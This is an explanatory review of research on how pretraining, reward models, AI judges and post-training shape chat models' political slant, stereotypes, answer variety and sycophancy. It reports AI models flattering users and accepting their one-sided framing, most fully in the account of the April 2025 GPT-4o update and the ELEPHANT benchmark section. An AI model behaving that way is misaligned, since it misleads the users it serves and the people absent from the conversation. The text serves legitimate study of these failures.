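Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's values remain. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two of the models with the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave them to variants of "Freedom". In general, Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

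The team then trained its own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the underlying model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that was not enough for the gap between Qwen and the other two models. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from one-word answers, which are very different from a paragraph about homelessness. The result also means that pretraining enters the reweighting formula twice, through π_base and through the reward.

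Inheritance from base models may help explain an older finding of political bias in reward models. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave reward models 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three public models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. They then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, after removing political content, and 11 of 12 still leaned left. Both sets of models favored the right-leaning side on taxation. The new models were based on Pythia, whose training text leans left on most policies, so they may have inherited the lean. The researchers found that writing style mostly could not explain it, but they did not identify the cause.

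In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) turned the scores of seven open reward models into probabilities over opinion survey answers and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and were further from groups with strong ideologies. Instructions to take a particular group's perspective did not correct the bias.

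These results are less contradictory than they look. Fulay's pairs force a choice between two partisan statements, while Elle's surveys also cover science and personal relationships. Elle's method may also produce closer matches for groups whose members disagree with each other. A reward model that scores all the options about equally produces a nearly flat distribution, which is closer to a divided group's answers than to a united group's. A close match therefore doesn't mean the model would favor a Southerner's framing over a New Englander's.

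Bias toward stereotypes also varies by category. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, five of them in depth, on pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, looked almost neutral overall because its preferences in different categories nearly cancelled out. It preferred the stereotype in about 64 percent of the pairs on gender and 58 percent on occupations, but the opposite in 57 percent of the pairs on race and 60 percent on religion.

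Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models clearly preferred gender stereotypes, and none clearly preferred the opposite. On race, the 16 were evenly split, and the higher-ranked ones tended to avoid stereotypes. Developers seem to have dealt with the prejudices they were looking for. A standard leaderboard wouldn't reveal the gender bias, since it had no significant relation to a model's rank.

The measurements depend partly on the test. On a second set of sentences, which differ only in their pronouns, some models favored women and others favored men. The model that showed the least bias there had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the first test. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also didn't train any chat models with these rewards, so the biases indicate the direction in which training would push a model but don't measure how much any product has changed.

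### Guidelines applied by AI judges

Developers increasingly have a language model do the rating, which is cheaper than paying people and lets them give the rater a long document of principles to apply. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews studies that found AI judges favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. They seem to favor their own writing because they favor any text that is easy for them to predict.

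*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that base models assign a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that leading reward models also respond to familiar phrasing, which can inflate the scores of some models' writing regardless of its quality.

Under this formula, if the reward includes a small bonus for familiarity, *a*·ln π_base(y|x), the trained model raises each base probability to the power 1 + *a*β. With *a* = 0.1 and β = 30, the power is 4. If two framings start at 60 and 40 percent, the more common one rises to 84 percent, although no rater preferred it for its content. This is one likely cause of default collapse.

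Models can reward different things even when they judge answers by the same detailed document. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria. They had three open models rank answers according to the constitution, then estimated how much weight each model's rankings gave to the 89 criteria that mattered most in their tests. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings rewarded it, Qwen's were close to neutral, and those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS penalized it.

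Because the weights are visible, a developer can change them. Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained models on the answers that then scored highest. The trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it, including for a type of text not in the training data. The judge detected sycophancy by comparing each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. This comparison is a practical version of the detector that Shapira's penalty requires, though it takes extra computation and still makes mistakes.

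The team also deliberately biased the preference labels by flipping some toward the job that fits the gender stereotype. A model trained with an ordinary reward model then recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and the bias spread to its movie recommendations. With the criteria-based reward, the recommendations changed little. That reward's discrimination criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so the reward had little way to learn the stereotype.

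Gaebler's political experiment is the most direct evidence that rewards can shift framings. Using 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, the team raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models moved to the right, even on topics that were not in the training data. By varying the weights, the team could move Gemma and Qwen across the whole range it found among existing models, from the most liberal to the most conservative. An OpenAI model scored each answer's political lean by estimating whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it more, so the scores mix framing with stance. Each model also learned from a fixed pool of answers, and continuous reinforcement learning might have side effects that this method avoids.

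The other weights also had political effects. When the team raised the reward for helpfulness, some models gave more liberal answers, most clearly a version of Gemma with a strong weight on conservative arguments. A developer trying only to make a model more helpful could therefore also change its political framings.

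## What changes between the base model and the chat model

Researchers measure how far post-training moves a model by putting the same questions to a base model and to the chat model built from it. The most common framing can change, and so can the variety of framings. Suppose a base model explains homelessness by rents in 50 percent of its answers, by addiction in 30 percent and by mental illness in 20 percent. If the chat model's shares are 30, 50 and 20, addiction becomes the most common explanation, but the answers are as varied as before. If the shares are 90, 6 and 4, rents remain the most common explanation, but the other two nearly disappear. A test has to measure both the most common answer and the variety of answers to detect both kinds of change.

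### Taking sides between countries

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the first kind of change in seven pairs of base and chat models from seven companies in France, the United States and China. They wrote short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error, while B calls the incursion deliberate. They replaced A and B with 28 pairs of countries and varied whether the country named first was the aggressor.

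For each scenario, Bladon and Bent asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model biased toward China should name China for the first question and the other country for the second. A model biased only toward one position or word would tend to give the same answer to both. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers reversed in at least 70 percent of model-language combinations.

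The score is the log-odds, ln[*P*(China) / *P*(other country)], averaged over both orders of the two countries. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The scores of all seven chat models in English were:

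| Chat model (country of maker) | Direct answer | After a sentence or two of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | −2.77 | −3.27 |
| Llama 3 (US) | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 (US) | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (China) | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (China) | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (China) | −0.72 | −0.38 |

On direct answers, post-training moved six of the seven models towards what Bladon and Bent count as the maker's side. The three Western models moved against China, and all the Chinese ones except Yi moved in its favor. "The maker's side" is a loose description, because only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China, and Mistral's chat model scored France at −1.46 when prompted in English and favored it (+0.45) only when prompted in French.

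Qwen's preference persisted through three rephrasings of the question, so it is probably not a quirk of wording. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced it by only about half. Of eight invented countries, Qwen also rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest.

But the preference was much smaller when Qwen explained itself first. Its score fell to +0.84, and its final choice favored China hardly more often than the other country (an average of +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Someone who reads an explained answer may therefore see much less bias than odds of 18 to 1 suggest. GLM's preference grew instead, from almost neutral to clearly against China, although it is one of the models that post-training moved towards China.

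The evidence for a pattern across companies is weaker than the evidence about Qwen. Six of the seven models shifted in the same direction, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives *p* = 0.032. One of the six is GLM, whose base model was already an outlier at −1.47 and may have been trained on instruction-style data before its official post-training. Without GLM, the split is five to one, and chance would produce one at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. All the models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

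The test may also miss preferences that base models have. It measures the probability of the answer letters A and B, and Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04 percent. Qwen's base model gave them 99.8 percent, so it used the format, but it could still have picked letters without connecting them to the countries, which would average out to about zero. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden preferences in base models.

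### Slant that base models already have

Other evidence points to pretraining. Most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues examined already took policy stances that matched their training text. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China by adding official news to its training data before identical fine-tuning. Bladon and Bent's own results also suggest this effect, since all seven of their base models were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. These gaps are mostly small, but they are in the direction Waight's team would predict.

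Measuring the politics of a base model is difficult. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) gave models opinion polls written for people and compared the models' answers with those of American demographic groups. Many researchers adopted this approach, but later work found that swapping "agree or disagree" for "disagree or agree" can change a chat model's answer, and one team concluded that surveys don't work on base models at all.

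Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid asking questions. They measure how well a model predicts what parties write, using perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens, perplexity is

2 to the power of −(1/*L*) · Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is calculated from the same sum that pretraining minimizes, apart from the base of the logarithm. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16, as if the model were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model. Lerner and Yvon would call a model fair if every party's texts were equally predictable to it.

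They tested five pairs of base and chat models on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and speeches in the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether. For the manifestos, they compared texts of similar length, because longer texts are easier to predict. They then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages by a variant of the measure that counts characters instead of tokens. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable 0, so equal treatment would give each an average of 2. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced these averages:

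| Party family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Post-training barely changed how the political groups ranked by perplexity. On the European speeches, the base and chat versions' perplexities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 across eight groups. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it.

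The pattern isn't a simple lean to the left. Llama's base model predicted the main center-left and center-right groups in the European Parliament almost equally well (17.7 and 17.8), and one right-wing Eurosceptic group about as well as those two. The Greens were harder to predict (21.0).

A model can predict a social democratic manifesto well and still produce arguments against it, because perplexity measures familiarity rather than agreement. A party's texts may also be hard to predict because they contain rare names or local disputes. These would affect any model both before and after post-training, so the correlation of 0.99 is less surprising. Perplexity still matters in practice, because chat models tended to translate a group's speeches less well when their base models had predicted them poorly.

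### How both can be true

Lerner and Yvon measure the probabilities a model assigns to text, while Bladon and Bent measure the choices it makes when asked. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also measures probabilities, for a small OLMo 2 model. Given pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotyped, the model assigned that one the higher probability in 59.1 percent of pairs after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9 percent after preference training and 59.4 percent at the end of reinforcement learning. Post-training seems to change a model's replies much more than the probabilities it assigns to text, which would also explain why chat models praise African Americans but still give more negative assessments of people who write in their dialect.

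"Neutral" also means something different in each case. A model can give two countries equal odds when they swap roles in the same dispute, yet predict some parties' texts better than others and be trained on text that leans heavily towards one side of a policy.

The topics also differ. Web text about climate policy or civil rights is plentiful and lopsided, so a base model can learn a lean from it. It has much less to learn from on a dispute that could involve any two countries. Bladon and Bent's interchangeable scenarios also exclude Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where official Chinese text is probably most distinctive. Their base models may look neutral partly because the test leaves out the subjects on which they would have learned the strongest lean.

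An average near zero can also hide strong disagreement. A base model has learned to continue texts by people who side with China and by people who side against it, and post-training influences which of them the chat model sounds like. By the reweighting formula, a slight preference among raters could be enough to cause the shift. At a β of 30, a reward gap of about 0.10 would move Qwen's log-odds by 3.06, and raters would produce that gap by choosing the pro-China answer 52.5 percent of the time. So the shift doesn't prove that Alibaba wanted a model that favors China. Bladon and Bent say their data can't distinguish a deliberate aim from a side effect of training for something else.

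On this account, pretraining supplies the range of possible positions, and post-training strongly influences which one the user reads. Bladon and Bent's title contrasts humans with data too sharply, because post-training also uses data, much of it written by other models. Earlier chat models also shaped Qwen's base model, so it is not purely a product of the web. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and to write some of it.

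### When the answers shift

Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which part of post-training changed the models they studied, because companies don't publish the intermediate versions. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models themselves and tested them at regular intervals. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

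Supervised fine-tuning set the stance, often very early. In WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 often gave neutral answers or declined to take a side. Training a small Llama base model on these conversations raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the neutral share by only 1 point but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. Because both versions started from the same model, this is good causal evidence that the choice of examples can determine a chat model's stance.

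Preference training usually changed less. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance, so the training had little to amplify. When Bhatia's team built pairs whose answers clearly differed in stance, preference training could substantially change the model's position. The effect also depended on the method, and on one popular dataset DPO raised support for climate action by 1 point, while a related method, SimPO, raised it by 27.

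The contents of the preference data therefore matter more than the name of the training stage. In an example from outside politics, *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a lean towards harmless options through the published snapshots of Olmo 3. The lean appeared during DPO in the conversational version, whose preference pairs compare chat answers, but never appeared in the reasoning version, whose pairs compare the quality of reasoning.

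In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model follows the mix of opinions in its training examples. They took survey questions from the dataset behind *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and kept those on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They then trained three base models on eleven mixtures of answers, with one group's share ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

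All the methods exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 percent of the examples matched one group, the model's answers matched that group on more than 70 percent of the questions where they matched either group. The preference also appeared, more weakly, on questions the examples didn't cover. Training that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated the imbalance least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the examples.

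A learned preference can be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed examples brought the models back to about the middle, but DPO on the same mix left them close to where they had started. To correct a strong lean with DPO, the team needed a clear majority of opinions from the other side. A company that discovers a slant late in training can't assume balanced preference data will fix it.

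When Liu's team trained smaller models on a slanted model's answers, the smaller models also picked up its preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

### Fewer different answers

The second change is a loss of variety. A different researcher named Liu (2026) measured it in *The Alignment Tax* by putting 200 questions that invite common misconceptions to the base and chat versions of Qwen3 14B. Each model answered every question ten times, and software grouped similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.26 for the base model to 3.58 for the chat model. The chat model's ten answers all landed in one group for 28.5 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent for the base model.

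That fall depends heavily on the setup. The answers stopped after 40 tokens, and the software grouped them by comparing pairs of letters rather than meanings. In a check on 50 of the questions, the chat model's average rose from 3.02 groups to 8.30 when it could write 200 tokens. Chat models from the Llama and Mistral families produced between 7 and 8 groups even at the short length. But longer answers can differ in wording and still make the same point. In a larger test, comparing by meaning put all ten answers in one group for 79 percent of questions, while comparing by letters did so for 40 percent.

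Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
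|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (conversational) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from the worked answers of only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues believe this is why it lost so much variety at the first stage. The Instruct model started from Think's fine-tuned version and recovered some of that variety when it learned from a wider range of sources. Switching off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back.

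Some of the loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers disappear. Among correct answers alone, 38 percent of the loss remained on one programming test and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost about 63 percent of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

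The results on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested questions about values, are the most relevant to framing and are less reassuring. Think lost 78 percent of its variety on these prompts, one of the largest falls in the study. Its answers became similar in content but often still contradicted one another, and the team can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a real range of views or confusion. Instruct's answers converged in both content and position.

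*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that much of this sameness already exists in the base model. The researchers asked models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain prompt, base models gave varied and sometimes odd answers. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, with no further training, Llama's base model called time a river in 87 percent of its answers, and Olmo 3's called it a thief in 85 percent.

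They also fine-tuned Llama on about a thousand examples that included one metaphor for each topic. If the metaphor was already the one the model used most, a single example made it much more common. But when the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river more often. The model needed five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor to adopt it. Fine-tuning on a few examples amplified the model's existing tendencies more easily than it created new ones.

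If framings behave like metaphors, a base model that gives varied answers about homelessness may already have a default framing that appears once it starts to write like an assistant. Nobody has shown this. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned only one base model, and their five poetic topics are very different from a policy dispute. Most of the other evidence on variety comes from mathematics, code, summaries and factual questions. It shows that post-training usually narrows a model's answers, but not how many framings of a social issue disappear.

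The narrowing also affects people who use chatbots in place of survey respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that post-training appears to make models better at estimating how opinions are distributed within a group, but worse at producing the range of answers its members would give. A pollster could therefore get a better result by asking a chat model for percentages than asking it to play a hundred respondents.

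### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default matters less if users can get something else by asking for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they still can after one-sided training. It uses nearly 3,000 everyday dilemmas organized by six dimensions of cultural values, such as individual against group goals, or planning against flexibility. Each dilemma has two reasonable answers, one for each side. One is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave it open.

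The team trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always choose the same side of one dimension. They excluded all the dilemmas about work and family from the training, and a third of the others. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished chat model, so the experiment measures the effect of further one-sided training, not the full change from base model to chat model.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly led to default collapse, with the models choosing the trained side on nearly all the unseen dilemmas. The effect was about as strong for work and family as for the topics they had trained on. For example, a model that had learned to put the group first in questions about school would also do so in questions about work. The models also favored the trained side when they answered in their own words.

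Steerability declined more gradually. The researchers described one side as a principle and told the models to follow it, even against their own inclination. At first the models could follow either side, but with more training they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. RLHF and DPO had the same effect, and it grew with optimization pressure.

A model might fail in this way because it refuses to follow the instruction or because it can no longer identify the answer the instruction calls for. To find out which, the team showed the models the same dilemmas and asked only which answer expressed a given principle. The models' ability to identify the right answer fell almost in step with their steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

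Brief training reversed the loss. The final Llama models had almost no steerability left, but after they were trained to match answers to principles, both recognition and steerability rose to over 90 percent on unseen dilemmas. The models mostly kept their one-sided default. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, because the recognition and steerability prompts have similar wording. Steerability also lasted longer in free writing, where some models could still argue for the opposing answer after they stopped picking it from a list. The earlier training may therefore have damaged the link between a principle and an answer before it damaged the model's knowledge of the opposing view.

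The risk for framings is that a user asks how someone who stresses individual responsibility sees homelessness and gets the standard answer about rents, slightly reworded. Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen and others that found published instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a wide range of tasks. Commercial training should still do less damage than an experiment that pushes in a single direction, because it combines many aims.

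### Training towards a chosen mix

Reducing the optimization pressure would preserve more variety, but would also weaken the useful effects of post-training. Dierking and colleagues propose adding a third term to the usual objective, so that training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) · KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *p* is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and *q* is a target mix that the developer chooses. A smaller η enforces the target more strictly. If *p*_R is the mix that ordinary training would produce, the best achievable mix is

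*p* ∝ *p*_R^(1−α) · *q*^α, with α = β / (β + η)

In the earlier example, raters preferred the rent framing by 55 to 45, and ordinary training at a β of 30 left the addiction framing in about one answer in 400. With an even target and an η of 10, α is 0.75 and the addiction framing keeps 18 percent. Even under unlimited pressure, its share would fall only to about 12 percent, whereas ordinary training would drive it to zero. The extra term changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that share a perspective, the model still favors those with higher rewards.

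The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two AI judges. One decides whether a prompt raises the issue, and the other rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Training then penalizes the gap between the target and the mix of answers across all relevant prompts, because measuring the mix for each prompt would require many more answers. But a model could meet a half-and-half target by always blaming rents when people ask about "housing" and always blaming addiction when they ask about "the streets", so individual users might still see only one side.

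The team has run only two preliminary trials of the method, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another dimension. The rewarded side came to dominate as intended, and answers on the other dimension moved closer to their target. The team has not yet shown that the method protects steerability. The developer must also decide what the mix should be, and an opinion poll, the training text and an even split would each produce a different mix.

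## User approval, engagement and advertising

A developer who sets a target mix of perspectives has to decide openly how often each one should appear. Companies that sell chatbots can also use a simpler guide, whether people like the answers and come back. Approval has commercial value because satisfied users keep their subscriptions and see more advertisements. Relying on it can also change framings without anyone at the company intending it, since people tend to like accounts in which they are in the right.

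### How approval enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a ChatGPT update went wrong, describes how the company trains its models. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the finished model's behavior.

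OpenAI uses feedback from users at two points. During training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can serve as one of the reward signals, which change the model directly. Once a new version is ready, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others keep the old one. The company compares the two on thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

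A/B tests influence framings, even without retraining the model, because companies use the results to decide what to release. Choosing the version users like best is much like the best-of-N selection that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy, except that the choice is among whole models rather than single answers.

Measures of user approval and engagement all come from the person who asked the question, usually soon after the answer. When a user describes a quarrel with a sister, the sister can't rate the answer. Nor can the people living in a homeless encampment when a nearby resident complains about it.

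### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

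An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, and the model can either take the user's side or question the user's account. The primary signal scores the questioning answer 0.3 higher, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the questioning answer leads by

0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

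If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the agreeing answer's combined score is 0.02 higher than the questioning answer's, even though each signal still scores both answers as before. With a β of 30 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the share of questioning answers drops from about 99 percent to 35 percent.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

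After two days of monitoring, the problem was clear. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data caused the change is weaker than later accounts tend to suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things at once, and published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal. The favorable A/B test is better evidence of a related problem, that user approval was a poor guide to the quality of the answers, because users liked a version that the company withdrew within days.

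The episode matters for framings because the fault went beyond compliments. If a user writes that colleagues are plotting against them and the model sympathizes without asking anything, it adopts the user's account of what the problem is and who caused it, and its answer omits whatever the user left out. The answer's stance, tone and framing then depend on which of the people involved asked ChatGPT.

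OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret the advice they got, but less so when they never find out that an account was one-sided.

### Measuring acceptance of the user's framing

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would endorse a false statement. Accounts of a quarrel or a grievance have no answer key, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. They gave 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and compared the replies with ones that people had written. GPT-4o judged all the replies:

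| Reply to a request for advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The last row is the most relevant to framing, and it has the smallest gap. People also accept a question's premise more often than not, and often they should. Cheng and colleagues therefore collected 3,777 statements that contain a doubtful assumption, such as a sweeping generalization or an unsupported claim about causes. The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86 percent of cases. When one user mentioned a "psycho girlfriend", a Qwen model replied that the girlfriend might be showing some concerning behaviors, while GPT-5 suggested dropping the label and asked what had happened.

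A high rate of agreement could also mean that models have more lenient values than the people who answered. To separate leniency from sycophancy, the team took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48 percent of the pairs. Lenient but consistent values would not easily explain this result, although the retold versions may make the other party's conduct look better than it was.

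These conflicts are personal, and the benchmark doesn't show that models treat political disputes the same way. But the mechanism would carry over easily. A tenant facing eviction and a landlord owed six months' rent could each describe the same dispute to a chatbot and come away with an explanation that blames the other.

The framing score also has problems. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, ran *ELEPHANT*'s scorers on replies by GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model. In one experiment, the validation score flagged both flattering and correct replies, and only the framing score distinguished them. But when the researchers varied the style of delivery, the framing score was high for correct replies too. Some of the replies counted in an 88 percent acceptance rate therefore probably reach a sound conclusion in a friendly way.

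*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that sycophancy scores also differ between the API and the public app. Most benchmarks use the API, so their figures may not match what ordinary users see.

### Where in training it appears

If users' approval were the main source of this behavior, it should appear mostly during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on the published snapshots of three small open models, using *ELEPHANT* and two other benchmarks. The table gives their results on the requests for advice, counting only coherent replies:

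| Share of replies | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3: validates feelings | 37% | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| SmolLM3: accepts framing | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Olmo 3: validates feelings | 47% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Olmo 3: accepts framing | 94% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Tülu 3: validates feelings | 44% | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Tülu 3: accepts framing | 92% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

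Validation rises steeply during supervised fine-tuning, but acceptance of the user's framing is already near its maximum in the base models. This makes sense for a system that predicts text, because the text after a description usually continues in the same terms. The figures for the base models are less certain than the others, since fewer than half of their replies were coherent enough to count.

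Olmo 3 is an exception because its preference training made replies more validating but less likely to accept the user's framing. Warmth and agreement about the facts of a case can therefore change in opposite directions, so a developer who reduces flattery may leave the model just as likely to accept the user's framing.

Across all three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one benchmark, the model reads a description of a person with stated opinions on politics, philosophy or language research, then gives its own view. The base models' answers matched the person's opinions about 72 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral, and the final models' answers matched 92 to 94 percent of the time. Most of that rise came before preference training for SmolLM3, while the largest increase for Olmo 3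 came afterwards, in the final round of reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples is more to blame than human preferences. That seems right for these three models, but users' approval could still be a cause in commercial ones. Larger models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from comparisons between models, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when a company rewards clicks from millions of users. In all three models' data, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on the team's internal measure of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that common preference datasets reward social sycophancy.

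### Why users reward it

The commercial incentive to produce sycophantic answers depends on whether people prefer them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the more realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

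Participants who got the endorsing version were more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers also compared what the two versions wrote and found that the endorsing one was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This difference in framing may explain why people became less willing to make amends, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and didn't test the explanation directly.

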